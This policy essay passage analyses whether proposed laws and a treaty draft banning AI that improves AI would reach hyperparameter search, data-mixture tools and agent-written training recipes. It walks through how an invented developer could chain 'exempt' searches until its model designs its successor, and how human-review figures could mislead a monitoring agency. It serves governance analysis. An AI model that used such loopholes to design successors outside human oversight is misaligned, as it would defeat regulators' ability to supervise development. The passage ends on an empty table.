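Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks behind such estimates use tasks whose answers software can check. Developers train models on this same kind of task through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which strengthens whatever behavior led to a correct answer. Salvaggio considers higher scores in coding and mathematics real improvements, but argues that they don't show that a model can decide what to investigate.

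Salvaggio cites an experiment that tested this ability. AI agents had to design and run studies of research questions taken from unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, without seeing the papers. The human researchers who had submitted the papers then graded the agents' studies. The agents could set up the software for an experiment, but they did not choose good hypotheses or change course when an approach was clearly failing. Salvaggio also argues that many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, so a closed loop of agents may run short of new ones.

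The AutoData searches give some support to the worry about convergence. GPT-5.5 kept reusing one kind of selection rule when it was minimizing loss, much as Curation-Bench agents drifted back to adjusting proportions. But recipe search is a poor example for Salvaggio's wider case, because software can usually compute its score. An agent that cannot pick a worthwhile research question may still be very good at lowering a loss that someone else has chosen. Salvaggio's objection is stronger against the idea that AI will soon run all of AI research than against the idea that it will design training recipes.

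Forecasters have also been too cautious before. Mowshowitz reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Doubts about the next year of progress should therefore probably carry less weight than they did a year ago, although this doesn't make Cotra's extrapolation right.

### A test across generations

Published results suggest that searching over data mixtures alone gives a one-time gain. The savings vary widely between studies, and a second search over a fixed list of domains has little left to find. It is less certain that the gains from agent-written recipes are one-time, because an agent can add new data or a new training method after exhausting the old options. But so far the measured gains come from small models and short post-training runs, and no published experiment has followed these recipes through several generations of agents.

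To test directly whether gains carry over to later generations, a developer could train two copies of the same base model with the same amount of computation, one using an ordinary recipe and the other using a recipe designed by an earlier agent. Both models would then search for a recipe for a third model, with the same tools and number of trial runs. If the first found a recipe that reduced the training needed by 10 percent and the second found one that reduced it by 12 percent, the agent-designed recipe would have produced a somewhat better recipe designer. If the next generation then achieved a 14 percent reduction, the gains would be building on each other, while 12.2 percent would suggest that they were fading.

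The second agent might also do no better than the first, even if it scored higher on the benchmark that guided its training, because a recipe that lowers loss on web pages does not necessarily make a model better at planning experiments. The developer would have to repeat each search several times, since gains as small as AutoData's are easy to confuse with random variation between runs. That would be affordable with small models, but only a few companies could run the test with the largest ones, and they might well keep the result confidential.

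## What proposed bans and monitoring rules say about automated search

Five proposals from legislators and campaigners to regulate AI that improves AI are relevant to automated tuning. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would forbid AI systems from playing a major role in improving other AI systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, numbered S. 5493 in the US Senate, would outlaw systems with certain capacities. Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that improve themselves. *Restricted Research*, Article VIII of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict improvements to the methods for creating the most capable ("frontier") models. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would require some developers to disclose how they use AI in their research, but would not ban anything.

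### Four searches under five texts

Suppose a company preparing a frontier model can search for its training recipe in four ways. Its engineers could try five learning rates on small models. They could choose a data mixture with DoReMi's proxy model or with RegMix's fitted formula. Or they could have an AI agent write and test whole recipes, then train the new model with the best one.

| Proposal | Learning-rate search | DoReMi | RegMix | Agent-written recipe |
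|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Probably allowed | Uncertain | Uncertain | Banned |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (banned traits only) | Probably allowed | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably banned |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Uncertain |
| Treaty draft, Article VIII | Uncertain | Uncertain for routine use | Uncertain for routine use | Restricted |
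| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Allowed; uncertain whether reportable | Allowed; probably reportable | Allowed; probably reportable | Allowed; reportable on request |

Much of the uncertainty is in the middle columns. A trained model has more influence over the result in DoReMi and RegMix than in a learning-rate search, but far less freedom than an agent.

### *A Narrow Path* and the "major role" test

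ControlAI's plan is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, for 20 years. One of its four safety conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". This condition is meant to keep the feedback between AI systems slow enough for people to supervise, and to stop anyone from using AI to get around other limits on development. National regulators would enforce the plan and could shut down training runs, revoke licenses and dissolve companies.

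The condition is less absolute than its name suggests. According to *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), a short note by a sympathetic critic, the plan would forbid AI from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs", but an AI assistant could still write "trivial functions" or correct typos in code. A language model that trained itself by optimizing parameters would break the rule.

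The critic objects that nobody could apply this boundary consistently, citing hyperparameter search. Many engineers run such searches with wandb, a tool for managing and recording experiments. The critic would call writing a search function for it trivial and so would allow an AI to do it. Engineers also often edit a function that an assistant has drafted. They could have written the function themselves, only more slowly, and it is unclear from the plan how much time the assistant must save before its role becomes major. The critic expects any such boundary to be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful, and expects AI companies to fight it because it interferes with their basic work.

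The critic is probably right that the function is trivial to write, but that is a reason to doubt the allowance, because how hard a search function is to write has little to do with what it can change. The same few lines of code can vary a learning rate or the shares of 17 domains, depending on the list they are given. Small pieces of code can also contain real discoveries. Karpathy's agent improved its model partly by adding a missing scaling factor, which is a small change to the code.

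The example also covers only writing the search. An assistant that writes the loop for an engineer who then chooses the values has done a small job, but an agent that also chooses the values, runs the search and trains a model with the result has designed part of the training, even if each function it wrote was trivial. A regulator applying the allowance would have to decide whether to judge each function separately or the whole task together. Judging each function separately would allow almost any recipe, because programmers normally build large programs from small functions.

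A vague boundary can still be workable, since courts often apply words like "major" and "reasonable", and a regulator could publish examples. The critic's broader complaint is that the condition isn't worth its cost. It mainly addresses two dangers, an accidental explosion in capabilities and hostile groups that use AI to build dangerous models faster. The critic considers the first controversial and thinks other measures would deal better with the second. The critic would prefer a cheaper plan centered on control evaluations, which test whether a developer could contain a model that tried to cause harm. The critic held these views only "semi-weakly" and wrote in October 2024, well before METR found signs that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so an accidental explosion may seem less remote now.

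### Whether a proxy or a fitted formula is a "found system"

In an online discussion of the plan, one of its authors replied to the critic that the policy would cover only a very small subset of AI activities. It would apply only to "found systems", meaning AI systems produced by mathematical optimization, and would exempt AI programs and other software that people write by hand. The critic then asked whether the definition would include nearly all useful AI systems, such as ChatGPT, because gradient descent finds their weights. If so, the critic wrote, the condition was still fairly onerous.

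The critic seems right about language models. The reply does help with ordinary software, such as a program that schedules training jobs, and with the simplest search, where an engineer typed the five learning rates and people wrote the code that tries them.

DoReMi's proxy is a found system, because gradient descent sets its 280 million parameters in the same way as ChatGPT's. RegMix's 512 tiny models are found systems for the same reason. The fitted formula takes more thought. In the earlier example with web text and code, the best straight line was

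loss = 3.52 − 0.3x

where x is the share of web text. "Best" here means that the line has the smallest total squared error. It misses each of the four measured losses by 0.04, so the total is 4 × 0.04² = 0.0064, and every other line has a larger total. Finding the two numbers in this formula is therefore mathematical optimization in the textbook sense. RegMix's decision trees also come from a procedure that reduces error step by step.

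A definition based only on where the numbers came from would cover far too much. Even an average solves an optimization problem, because it is the number with the smallest sum of squared distances to the data. The average of 3, 5 and 10 is 6, which gives a sum of 9 + 1 + 16 = 26. A spreadsheet that averages test scores would meet this half of the definition.

Most of the limiting must therefore come from the other half, the requirement that the thing be an AI system. On any ordinary view, a 280-million-parameter language model meets that requirement, a straight line with two coefficients does not, and RegMix's trees are somewhere in between. LightGBM, which builds them, is a standard machine-learning program, so an engineer might call its output an AI model, but each tree only sorts mixtures by simple numerical tests. Bayesian optimization raises the same difficulty because it also relies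 on a fitted model. An engineer could therefore move a learning-rate search closer to the boundary just by replacing the typed list with a slightly more efficient tool.

The ban applies only if a found system also has a major role. In a learning-rate search, the small trial models are found systems, but engineers use them to test learning rates, and a rule written by people picks the rate with the lowest loss. RegMix's tiny models have much the same role, but its fitted formula has a larger one because it selects a mixture that nobody has tried. DoReMi uses the proxy model's losses directly to set the domain weights.

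Whether that counts as major depends on whether the regulator measures a role by its effect or by the decisions left to it. DoReMi's proxy had a large effect in the main experiment, where its weights made the target model clearly more accurate. But it was left very little to decide, because people chose the domains, the objective and the formula for updating the weights. Measuring by decisions better fits the plan's stated aim of keeping AI development supervisable, though a regulator worried about sudden jumps in capability might still prefer to measure by effect.

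The agent is much easier to classify, because its language model is a found system and writing a complete recipe is a major role under either measure. The programs it writes are harder to classify. No person wrote AutoData's winning selection programs, but they are ordinary code rather than optimized weights. One could call such a program "found" because it scored best of 200 candidates. If a regulator disagreed, a company might have the agent write a selection program this year, reuse it next year without the agent, and argue that no found system took part in the later search.

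### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In Congress, Sanders and Casar proposed banning systems instead of a kind of research. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that their bill, presented on September 23, 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. A bill in the United Kingdom would also ban superintelligent AI, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

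In their summary, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. No proxy model or fitted formula is close to meeting either criterion.

That summary omits the provision that matters for recipe search. Del Schlangen (2026), writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a further ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them, even for internal use. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. The bill uses the term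 "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would ban a role, so a company could keep a powerful language model as long as it did not use the model for AI research. The precursor rule would instead ban a capacity, making any model able to automate such research illegal even if its owner used it only to answer customers' letters. Under that rule, the invented exemption for "hyperparameter optimisation" would permit an agent's activity, but possessing the agent would still be a crime.

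Whether the ban covers simpler tools depends largely on what counts as automating "the process" of research and development. If automating any part of the process is enough, a program that tries five learning rates has the banned capacity, because engineers used to do this by hand. If a system must automate most of the process, DoReMi and RegMix are far outside the ban, because they choose a few numbers and people do the rest. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, since a learning-rate search could hardly lead to superintelligence.

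DoReMi might also raise a question under "greatly accelerate", because its target model matched the baseline's final accuracy in less than half the steps. That is a faster training run, but research speeds up only if the company uses the saved time to run more experiments. A prosecutor could argue that companies do this.

The argument that the bill would ban leading AI agents is stronger. Schlangen points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", and concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies develop today. It is debatable whether the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as a great acceleration, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

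Schlangen opposes the bill, and a court would not have to accept a press release as evidence of what a model can do. A developer could reasonably defend itself against the charge of automation by citing METR's finding that Anthropic's AI could not yet make major contributions to key training work on its own. That defense may not hold for long, and it would not help against the charge of great acceleration, since METR attributed most of the speedup to AI.

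Companies and governments already monitor for similar capabilities without banning them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites Google DeepMind, which describes the risk in terms of models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", and notes that British and American government bodies also evaluate capabilities related to autonomous AI research. Evaluators can score a model and leave others to decide how to respond, but a criminal ban needs a threshold, and the only one in the precursor rule is the word "greatly".

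The penalties make this vagueness more serious. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". Schlangen says the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it, so an engineer who suspected that a new search tool could automate research, and installed it without checking, might be liable. Cautious lawyers would probably tell companies to treat everything marked "uncertain" in the table as banned.

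An exemption in the full text could change these answers, but the sponsors' summary mentions none. An exemption might make no difference to a company preparing a frontier model, because the bill would separately pause advanced AI development until the new agency had established rules and a process for reviewing models. During the pause, the company would have no frontier run to tune. The hospital statistician could presumably carry on, since a model that predicts readmissions is not advanced AI in any normal sense. The pause depends on what a developer trains, not on how it picks the settings, so drafters could avoid restricting routine users without exempting AutoML.

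Casar has since called for a narrower bill. In November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In a podcast interview, Casar called a "skinny bill" "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, but according to Reason, that bill does not define recursive self-improvement. A skinny bill would have to define it, and its drafters would have to decide whether the definition covers tuning.

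### Khanna's planned ban on models that improve themselves

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would use self-improvement as its criterion for coverage. It would cover models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Stan reports that the ban would last until federal guardrails existed and an agency approved the activity. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary.

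The public descriptions of the bill date from late September, when Khanna had given CNBC a summary and still planned to introduce the bill. Khanna had apparently not introduced it by early December. A summary doesn't show how the bill would treat close cases, and the final wording may differ.

The three simpler searches would probably be allowed under the summary's terms. A learning-rate search improves a large model but leaves the small trial models unchanged. DoReMi's proxy helps to train a different model, and the developers then discard the proxy. Training a large model on the mixture chosen with RegMix's formula does not make the formula better at predicting losses.

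The agent is a harder case because of the word "self". When GPT-5.5 wrote selection programs for AutoData, it improved small models but did not change itself. That looks like one AI system improving another, which is not in the summary. But a company could have its best agent write the training recipe for the agent's own successor, which would have new weights and a new version number. If the law treated the successor as a separate model, no model would have improved itself. The ban would still cover a model that rewrote its own weights while running, but it would not cover the most plausible route to recursive self-improvement.

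Treating a model and its successors as one system would fix this, but it would also cover much more. AI companies routinely use older models to prepare data for newer ones. If NVIDIA had trained its next Nemotron on the web pages that Nemotron-340B helped grade for CLIMB, the grading might count as a step in self-improvement under a broad reading. The text would have to distinguish between grading documents and designing the recipe, and the summary provides no way to do so.

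Other parts of the plan could make these definitions less important. The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report to it. These auditors could see whether an engineer or an agent had written a recipe, and whether anyone had checked it. Employees who disabled logging would face criminal penalties, which matters because logs are likely to be the best record of what an agent tried. The agency could also approve harmless searches individually. These approvals would partly serve as an exemption, but companies run so many searches that the agency would soon need general categories.

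### A treaty article that covers human and AI research alike

Article VIII of the treaty draft avoids the problem of "self" because it applies whether an engineer or an agent makes the improvement. Its list of *Restricted Research* includes "Improvements to the methods used to create frontier models" if they would make models more capable or AI more efficient to develop or use. The article also restricts decentralized training methods, training methods designed for consumer hardware, research on forms of AI other than machine learning, and work on better AI chips.

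A division of the ISIA, an international agency, would classify each restricted research activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent Banned research and could not support it through funding, teaching or publication.

Whether research is restricted under this article depends largely on whether it improves a method or uses one. Inventing DoReMi or RegMix for frontier models would have been restricted, since both were meant to produce a better model from the same computation. Running RegMix again on a new corpus is less clear, because the company gets 17 new numbers but its method stays the same. A search over five learning rates is similar, because trying several values is already part of the method. A general rule for setting the rate, such as the K2 Team's, looks more like an improvement.

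A company could hardly make this argument for an agent that writes recipes, because every program the agent tries may be a new method, and the company uses the agent because it hopes to find one. So the article separates routine tuning from open-ended search fairly well, though it mentions neither. A serious drawback is that it would restrict a graduate student with a good idea about frontier training on the same terms.

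Monitoring would also be difficult. RegMix's 512 small training runs together used about 1/680,000 of the computation needed to pretrain the K2 Team's largest model, estimated by multiplying active parameters by tokens. An inspector who looked only for large training runs would miss a search this small. Governments would need access to companies' research records, and would still have trouble finding small groups working elsewhere.

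The treaty leaves uncertain cases to the division, which could interpret the categories, change their definitions and move the boundary between Controlled and Banned, either on its own judgment of changing conditions or at a researcher's request. It could announce that learning-rate searches were acceptable, and later restrict the same searches if an agent ran them. Congress would take much longer to amend an exemption that companies had come to rely on. As an example of how quickly categories can age, notes to the article cite AlphaGo, a leading AI system in 2016, whose development does not fit neatly into today's split between pretraining and post-training.

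The drawback is that a researcher might start a project lawfully and find it banned halfway through. A ban would also extend to publication, so a later paper on data mixtures might become illegal to share. The history of US atomic research is relevant here. A 1946 law tightly restricted that research, and in 1954 Congress in effect added an exemption, passing another law so that private companies could receive some of the restricted data and build a civilian nuclear industry. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. A ban on publishing training methods would probably raise the question again.

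Companies would have their own reasons to resist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists the disadvantages of an agreement, including costs to industry and financial markets and leaks of sensitive information through verification, but still describes it as better than a race to build superintelligence. Recipe search is exposed to such leaks because a data mixture or a twenty-line selection program is short enough that an inspector could memorize it and take it to a competitor.

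### Disclosure without a prohibition

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would require far less. The bill, led by Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, more information about AI's role in building AI. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

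Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, NIST's director could sign an agreement to evaluate a frontier model before release only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to develop the model. The developer might have to provide any measure of this that it already kept, or an estimate of how much AI did "without human review" and the method behind the estimate. Every evaluation would also have to test whether the model could carry out AI research autonomously. NIST would use this and other information to assess trends.

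A tuning exemption would have little purpose here. The disclosure covers AI systems that "facilitate or conduct" research or development, which certainly includes an agent and probably includes DoReMi's proxy and RegMix's models. A literal reading might even include the trial models in a learning-rate search. But a broad reading would be only a small burden, because a developer who is unsure can add a paragraph to a report. Under a ban, the same developer would have to cancel the search or risk prosecution. The director would also decide which systems count as frontier AI, so ordinary users of AutoML would have nothing to report.

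The obligation depends on an agreement, so a company that did not want NIST to evaluate its model would have no duty to disclose anything under this bill. Even with an agreement, a company would have to disclose only what the director asked for. The report would typically arrive when the model was nearly finished, too late to affect the choice of recipe.

Measuring human review is promising, but the figures could be misleading. Suppose an agent tries 200 selection programs overnight, and an engineer reads only the winner in the morning. The company could accurately report that 99.5 percent of the agent's work had no human review, or zero percent if it counts only the program that affected the final model. NIST would need to know how the company calculated its figure to interpret it.

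The figure would also be a poor measure of the quality of the review. An engineer learns far more about the training data from reading DoReMi's 22 weights than from reading AutoData's twenty lines of code. Even if the engineer approved whatever scored best, the company could report that a person had reviewed the recipe. NIST could reduce this problem by asking what the reviewer had examined and how often reviewers had rejected an agent's proposal.

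### Techniques and configurations

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, of the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, examines how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

A rule based on how a search is configured would probably work better than one based on the technique it uses. Suppose one company's language model suggests five learning rates to an engineer, who tests them and picks one. Another company's model picks the rates itself and trains its successor, which runs the next search. Both companies are using a language model for hyperparameter search, so a rule based on the technique would treat them alike. But the second setup removes the engineer and connects each search to the next, which could let gains build on one another.

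The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, "but no consensus on what that should look like". The institute is working on guidance with developers and researchers. Until that guidance exists, a legislator who wants to exempt routine tuning will have to define "routine" from scratch.

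## How a tuning exemption could cover open-ended design, and wording that would limit it

The one-sentence exemption invented earlier, "This prohibition does not apply to hyperparameter optimisation", defines neither the settings nor the searches it covers. A company that wanted its current model to design the next one could try to bring that work under the exemption by describing every training choice as a setting, running several exempt searches one after another, pointing out that each changes little, and then letting the resulting model run the next search. This strategy depends on describing choices as settings, and the company would have good expert support for doing so.

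### Code as a hyperparameter

*Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Zhang, Desai and colleagues, 2023) defines the task in the same form as the earlier formula for choosing a mixture: find the hyperparameter λ whose trained model has the lowest loss on held-out data. This definition covers any λ that a computer can turn into a trained model, even if λ is not a number. Zhang and colleagues first had language models suggest ordinary settings, then had them write the code that defines the model and its optimizer. They observe that code generation "can also be viewed as hyperparameter tuning", with the text of the program as the hyperparameter. In a test with five trials, generating code did better than random search and about as well as having a language model choose among settings that people had specified. Zhang and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has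 to list the settings or their ranges, but this is a drawback for someone drafting an exemption, because the best reason to exempt five learning rates was that a person had already listed and accepted each one.

Some AutoML researchers use the term just as broadly. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) describe Karpathy's autoresearch as letting an agent "optimize hyperparameters by editing training code directly". They needed a fixed list of settings to compare agents with conventional tuning software, so they wrote a program that collected every constant with a name in capitals from the training script. It found 14, including four learning rates, the number of layers and the pattern of long and short attention windows. They set only the ranges by hand, so whether a design choice counted as a hyperparameter depended on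 how a programmer had written its name.

A court could also find support for a narrower meaning. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analyzed 10,469 experiments in which two AI agents built systems to recognize collisions in dashcam video. Differences in architecture explained 94 percent of the variation in results, and settings within an architecture explained 6 percent. On a second collision dataset, architecture explained 75 percent. Li concludes that the agents did more than tune hyperparameters. But *Large Language Models for Constructing and Optimizing Machine Learning Workflows* (2024), a survey, classifies architecture search as a type of hyperparameter optimization.

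Li's distinction is sensible, but an exemption that relied only on the word "hyperparameter" would not enforce it. The agents chose from six pretrained image and video models, five encoders, four ways of pooling the output and various training options, which make 108,000 combinations. A company could number the combinations from 1 to 108,000, call the number a hyperparameter and search for the best one.

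### One developer and five searches

Suppose an invented developer, Tarnbrook, trains a large language model every year and files all its searches under hyperparameter optimization.

In the first year, Tarnbrook runs only the five-value learning-rate search. An engineer lists the values, and the search just selects the best of the five.

In the second year, Tarnbrook adds a RegMix-style search over the shares of 17 domains. People still decide everything else, and they can change any of the shares before the large run.

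In the third year, the company's current model divides up the corpus before the search begins. It reads samples of web pages, proposes 40 categories and assigns every document to one of them. People decide the number of categories and how to score the results, and they can still overrule a weight, but they no longer decide which documents each weight applies to. If the model has put medical research and press releases in one category, people can't give one more weight than the other.

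In the fourth year, an agent writes programs that select documents, as in AutoData. People choose the corpus, the number of documents, the score and the number of trials, but the agent devises the selection rules.

In the fifth year, the current model writes the whole recipe for its successor, including the architecture, data programs, optimizer, training stages and post-training. It tests candidate recipes on small models and submits the best one. People set the budget and the benchmark and decide whether to start the large run. Tarnbrook's lawyers still call this tuning, because the software tries candidates, scores them and keeps the best.

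Companies already do some of what Tarnbrook does in its fifth year. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the company's merged code. Neither statement means that a model designs its successor alone.

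### Small steps and chained searches

Each of Tarnbrook's searches differs from the previous year's by one change, so its lawyers can always argue that a regulator who accepted the last search should accept the next. The company's records would also look routine. In Li's experiments, each agent proposed three to five basic designs per cycle, and ordinary software expanded them into about 25 candidates by varying settings such as the learning rate. More than three-quarters of the candidates were variations on a design. An inspector who sampled runs at random would mostly find conventional tuning, although the choice of design had a much larger effect than the settings did.

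Tarnbrook could even assemble a recipe from separate searches for the documents, their shares, the architecture and the numerical settings. With 100 options in each search, the company would try 400 candidates and end up with one of 100 million possible recipes. The clause exempts each search and doesn't limit how the company combines the results.

From the third year on, the model that Tarnbrook has just trained helps to run the next search. In the first two years, a better model made no difference to the following search, which still used an engineer's list, a random sampler and a fitted formula. It remains uncertain whether this feedback would make gains compound, but a ban on recursive self-improvement exists to prevent it, and on the broad reading the clause would permit it.

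### Why a compute threshold would miss the search

A regulator might hope to catch the later searches by the computing power they use. Several AI laws already use computing thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

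For large language models, guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give this estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For RegMix, Liu and colleagues trained 512 models with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, so the whole search took about

512 × 6 × 10⁶ × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is roughly 33 million times smaller than 10²⁶. The true figure is probably several times higher, because the parameter count leaves out the embedding tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up much of a tiny model. That would still be millions of times smaller than 10²⁶.

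The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, calculated by multiplying the number of processors, the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. One of the Commission's examples assumes half of an H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second. For AutoData, the two methods nearly agree. Meng and colleagues trained each 125-million-parameter proxy on about 0.42 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Ten minutes on one H100 at that speed gives 3.0 × 10¹⁷.

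| Search | Estimated operations | Times below 10²⁵ | Times below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegMix, 512 runs | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 million | 33 million |
| PostTrainBench, ten hours on one H100 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 560,000 | 5.6 million |
| AutoData, one search of 200 steps | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Li's agents, 27 days | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 1,700 | 17,000 |

These figures exclude the computation the language models used to write their proposals, but they show how far the trial runs fall below either threshold. The gap would be even wider under a rule that counted only the largest single run. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because one H100 performs as many operations as the whole RegMix search in under two hours. A limit low enough to cover that search would also cover anyone who rented an H100 for an afternoon.

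Counting the search's computation as part of the final run is more promising in principle. For models near the EU threshold, the European Commission counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic documents and trains on ten, the computation for all 100 counts. But its guidelines exclude computation that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to better training techniques. Tarnbrook's first search fits that exception, because the engineer learns which rate works. In the fifth year, the model puts its findings straight into the recipe, and perhaps no person learns anything. The computation would then arguably count.

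That distinction is close to the one a drafter of a tuning exemption needs, but it would rarely affect whether a model crosses the threshold, because the guidelines accept compute estimates within 30 percent. Thirty percent of the 10²⁵ threshold is about as much compute as a million RegMix searches use.

### How courts might read the clause

The main reply is that a court would not let Tarnbrook use the exemption this way. Judges often consider an exemption's purpose, and Parliament or Congress would hardly ban AI systems from improving AI systems and then permit the most direct way of doing so.

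The UK Supreme Court rejected a comparable maneuver in *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and others v Rossendale Borough Council and another* (2021). Owners of empty commercial buildings had leased them to shell companies that qualified for an exemption from local property tax, so neither paid, as the law firm CMS's *Uncertain future for rates mitigation schemes following Supreme Court judgment in Rossendale* explains. The tax fell on the person "entitled to possession", which, read literally, meant the shell company. According to Estates Gazette, a property magazine, the court reasoned that the landlord had kept control throughout, and that the literal reading would defeat the law's purpose of bringing empty buildings back into use. A judge could similarly look past the label "tuning" and ask who had designed the successor.

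However, the judgment only let the councils pursue their claims, and arguments about its reach have continued. The legal database vLex lists 56 cases related to *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and Others v Rossendale Borough Council and another*, including Court of Appeal judgments that cite it on how to interpret a law by its purpose. In *R (Emeraldshaw Limited) v Sheffield Magistrates' Court*, Holgate (2025) described the "legal basis and scope" of the 2021 decision as the central issue in another appeal more than four years later, which is long enough for Tarnbrook to train several models.

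American decisions support both broad and narrow readings of exemptions. In *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an overtime pay law that exempts "any salesman, partsman, or mechanic primarily engaged in selling or servicing automobiles". Service advisors at a car dealership sell repair work but neither sell cars nor spend most of their time fixing them. The court held, five to four, that the exemption covers them. It relied partly on a dictionary in which "servicing" can mean providing a service, and it treated "any" and "or" as signs of breadth. Tarnbrook's lawyers could use the paper by Zhang and colleagues as the dealership used the dictionary.

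Under an older rule, courts applied such exemptions only to cases "plainly and unmistakably within their terms and spirit", according to the law firm Venable (2018). That rule would have excluded Tarnbrook's fifth-year search and probably the fourth. *Encino* replaced it with a "fair reading", at least for the law in that case. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the majority also did not think an exemption should be read more narrowly because Congress had failed to foresee some of its uses. A fair reading need not be the broadest one, but Tarnbrook would no longer face a presumption in favor of a narrow one.

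In *County of Maui v. Hawaii Wildlife Fund* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court gave more weight to purpose. The case concerned whether a polluter needs a permit if its waste reaches the sea through groundwater rather than straight from a pipe. The majority required one for "the functional equivalent of a direct discharge". The Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, quotes the majority's worry that the county's reading would open a "large and obvious loophole". By the same reasoning, a chain of exempt searches that produces a successor's recipe could be the functional equivalent of designing the successor. But Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the *Encino* opinion, dissented, and E&E News' *Inside the Supreme Court’s new Clean Water Act test* reports his objection that the majority had departed from the text. American courts also tend to resolve real doubts about criminal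 laws in the defendant's favor, which would help Tarnbrook if the ban carried prison terms.

An agency could settle some of these doubts sooner by publishing an interpretation, as the European Commission has done for the AI Act, but such guidance may not last. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. In the dispute over service advisors, the US Department of Labor first excluded them from the exemption, included them in 1978, and excluded them again in 2011. The Supreme Court refused to defer to the last change because the department had not explained it properly, even though the industry had relied on the earlier view.

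The online essay *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a ban can't leave this kind of uncertainty. Its author expects in-house lawyers to find the gray areas and advise companies on how to get around the ban, as they do with tax, where companies get away with "maybe 80%". The figure is a guess, but the comparison is a good one. A regulator that wins in court after five years can't undo what other developers have learned from the models, whereas a tax authority can still collect the money. The essay recommends precise thresholds like those in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It considers compute caps too blunt, and Tarnbrook's searches support that view.

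### When the loophole would matter less

Even a badly worded exemption might do limited harm if other rules covered the final training run. Training a frontier model takes a large data center and months of work, so a regulator could find the run without knowing about the search that preceded it. If the developer needed a license for the run, the regulator could ask where the recipe came from. The exemption would matter most under a law that banned only the use of AI in research and did not restrict large training runs.

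Tarnbrook's first two searches are also of little concern. Finding better domain weights probably yields a one-time gain, and people can read the result. A narrow exemption that excluded such searches would burden many university groups and small companies and prevent very little. A drafter should therefore draw the line between the second and fourth years, though the third is a difficult case.

### Four limits on the exemption

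A drafter could confine the exemption to numerical settings, exclude searches in which a general-purpose AI model proposes the candidates, withdraw the exemption when the results are used for a frontier model, or require logs and human approval. The table shows which of Tarnbrook's searches would remain exempt, assuming Tarnbrook trains frontier models.

| Search | Numerical settings only | No general-purpose proposer | No frontier use | Logs and approval |
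|---|---|---|---|---|
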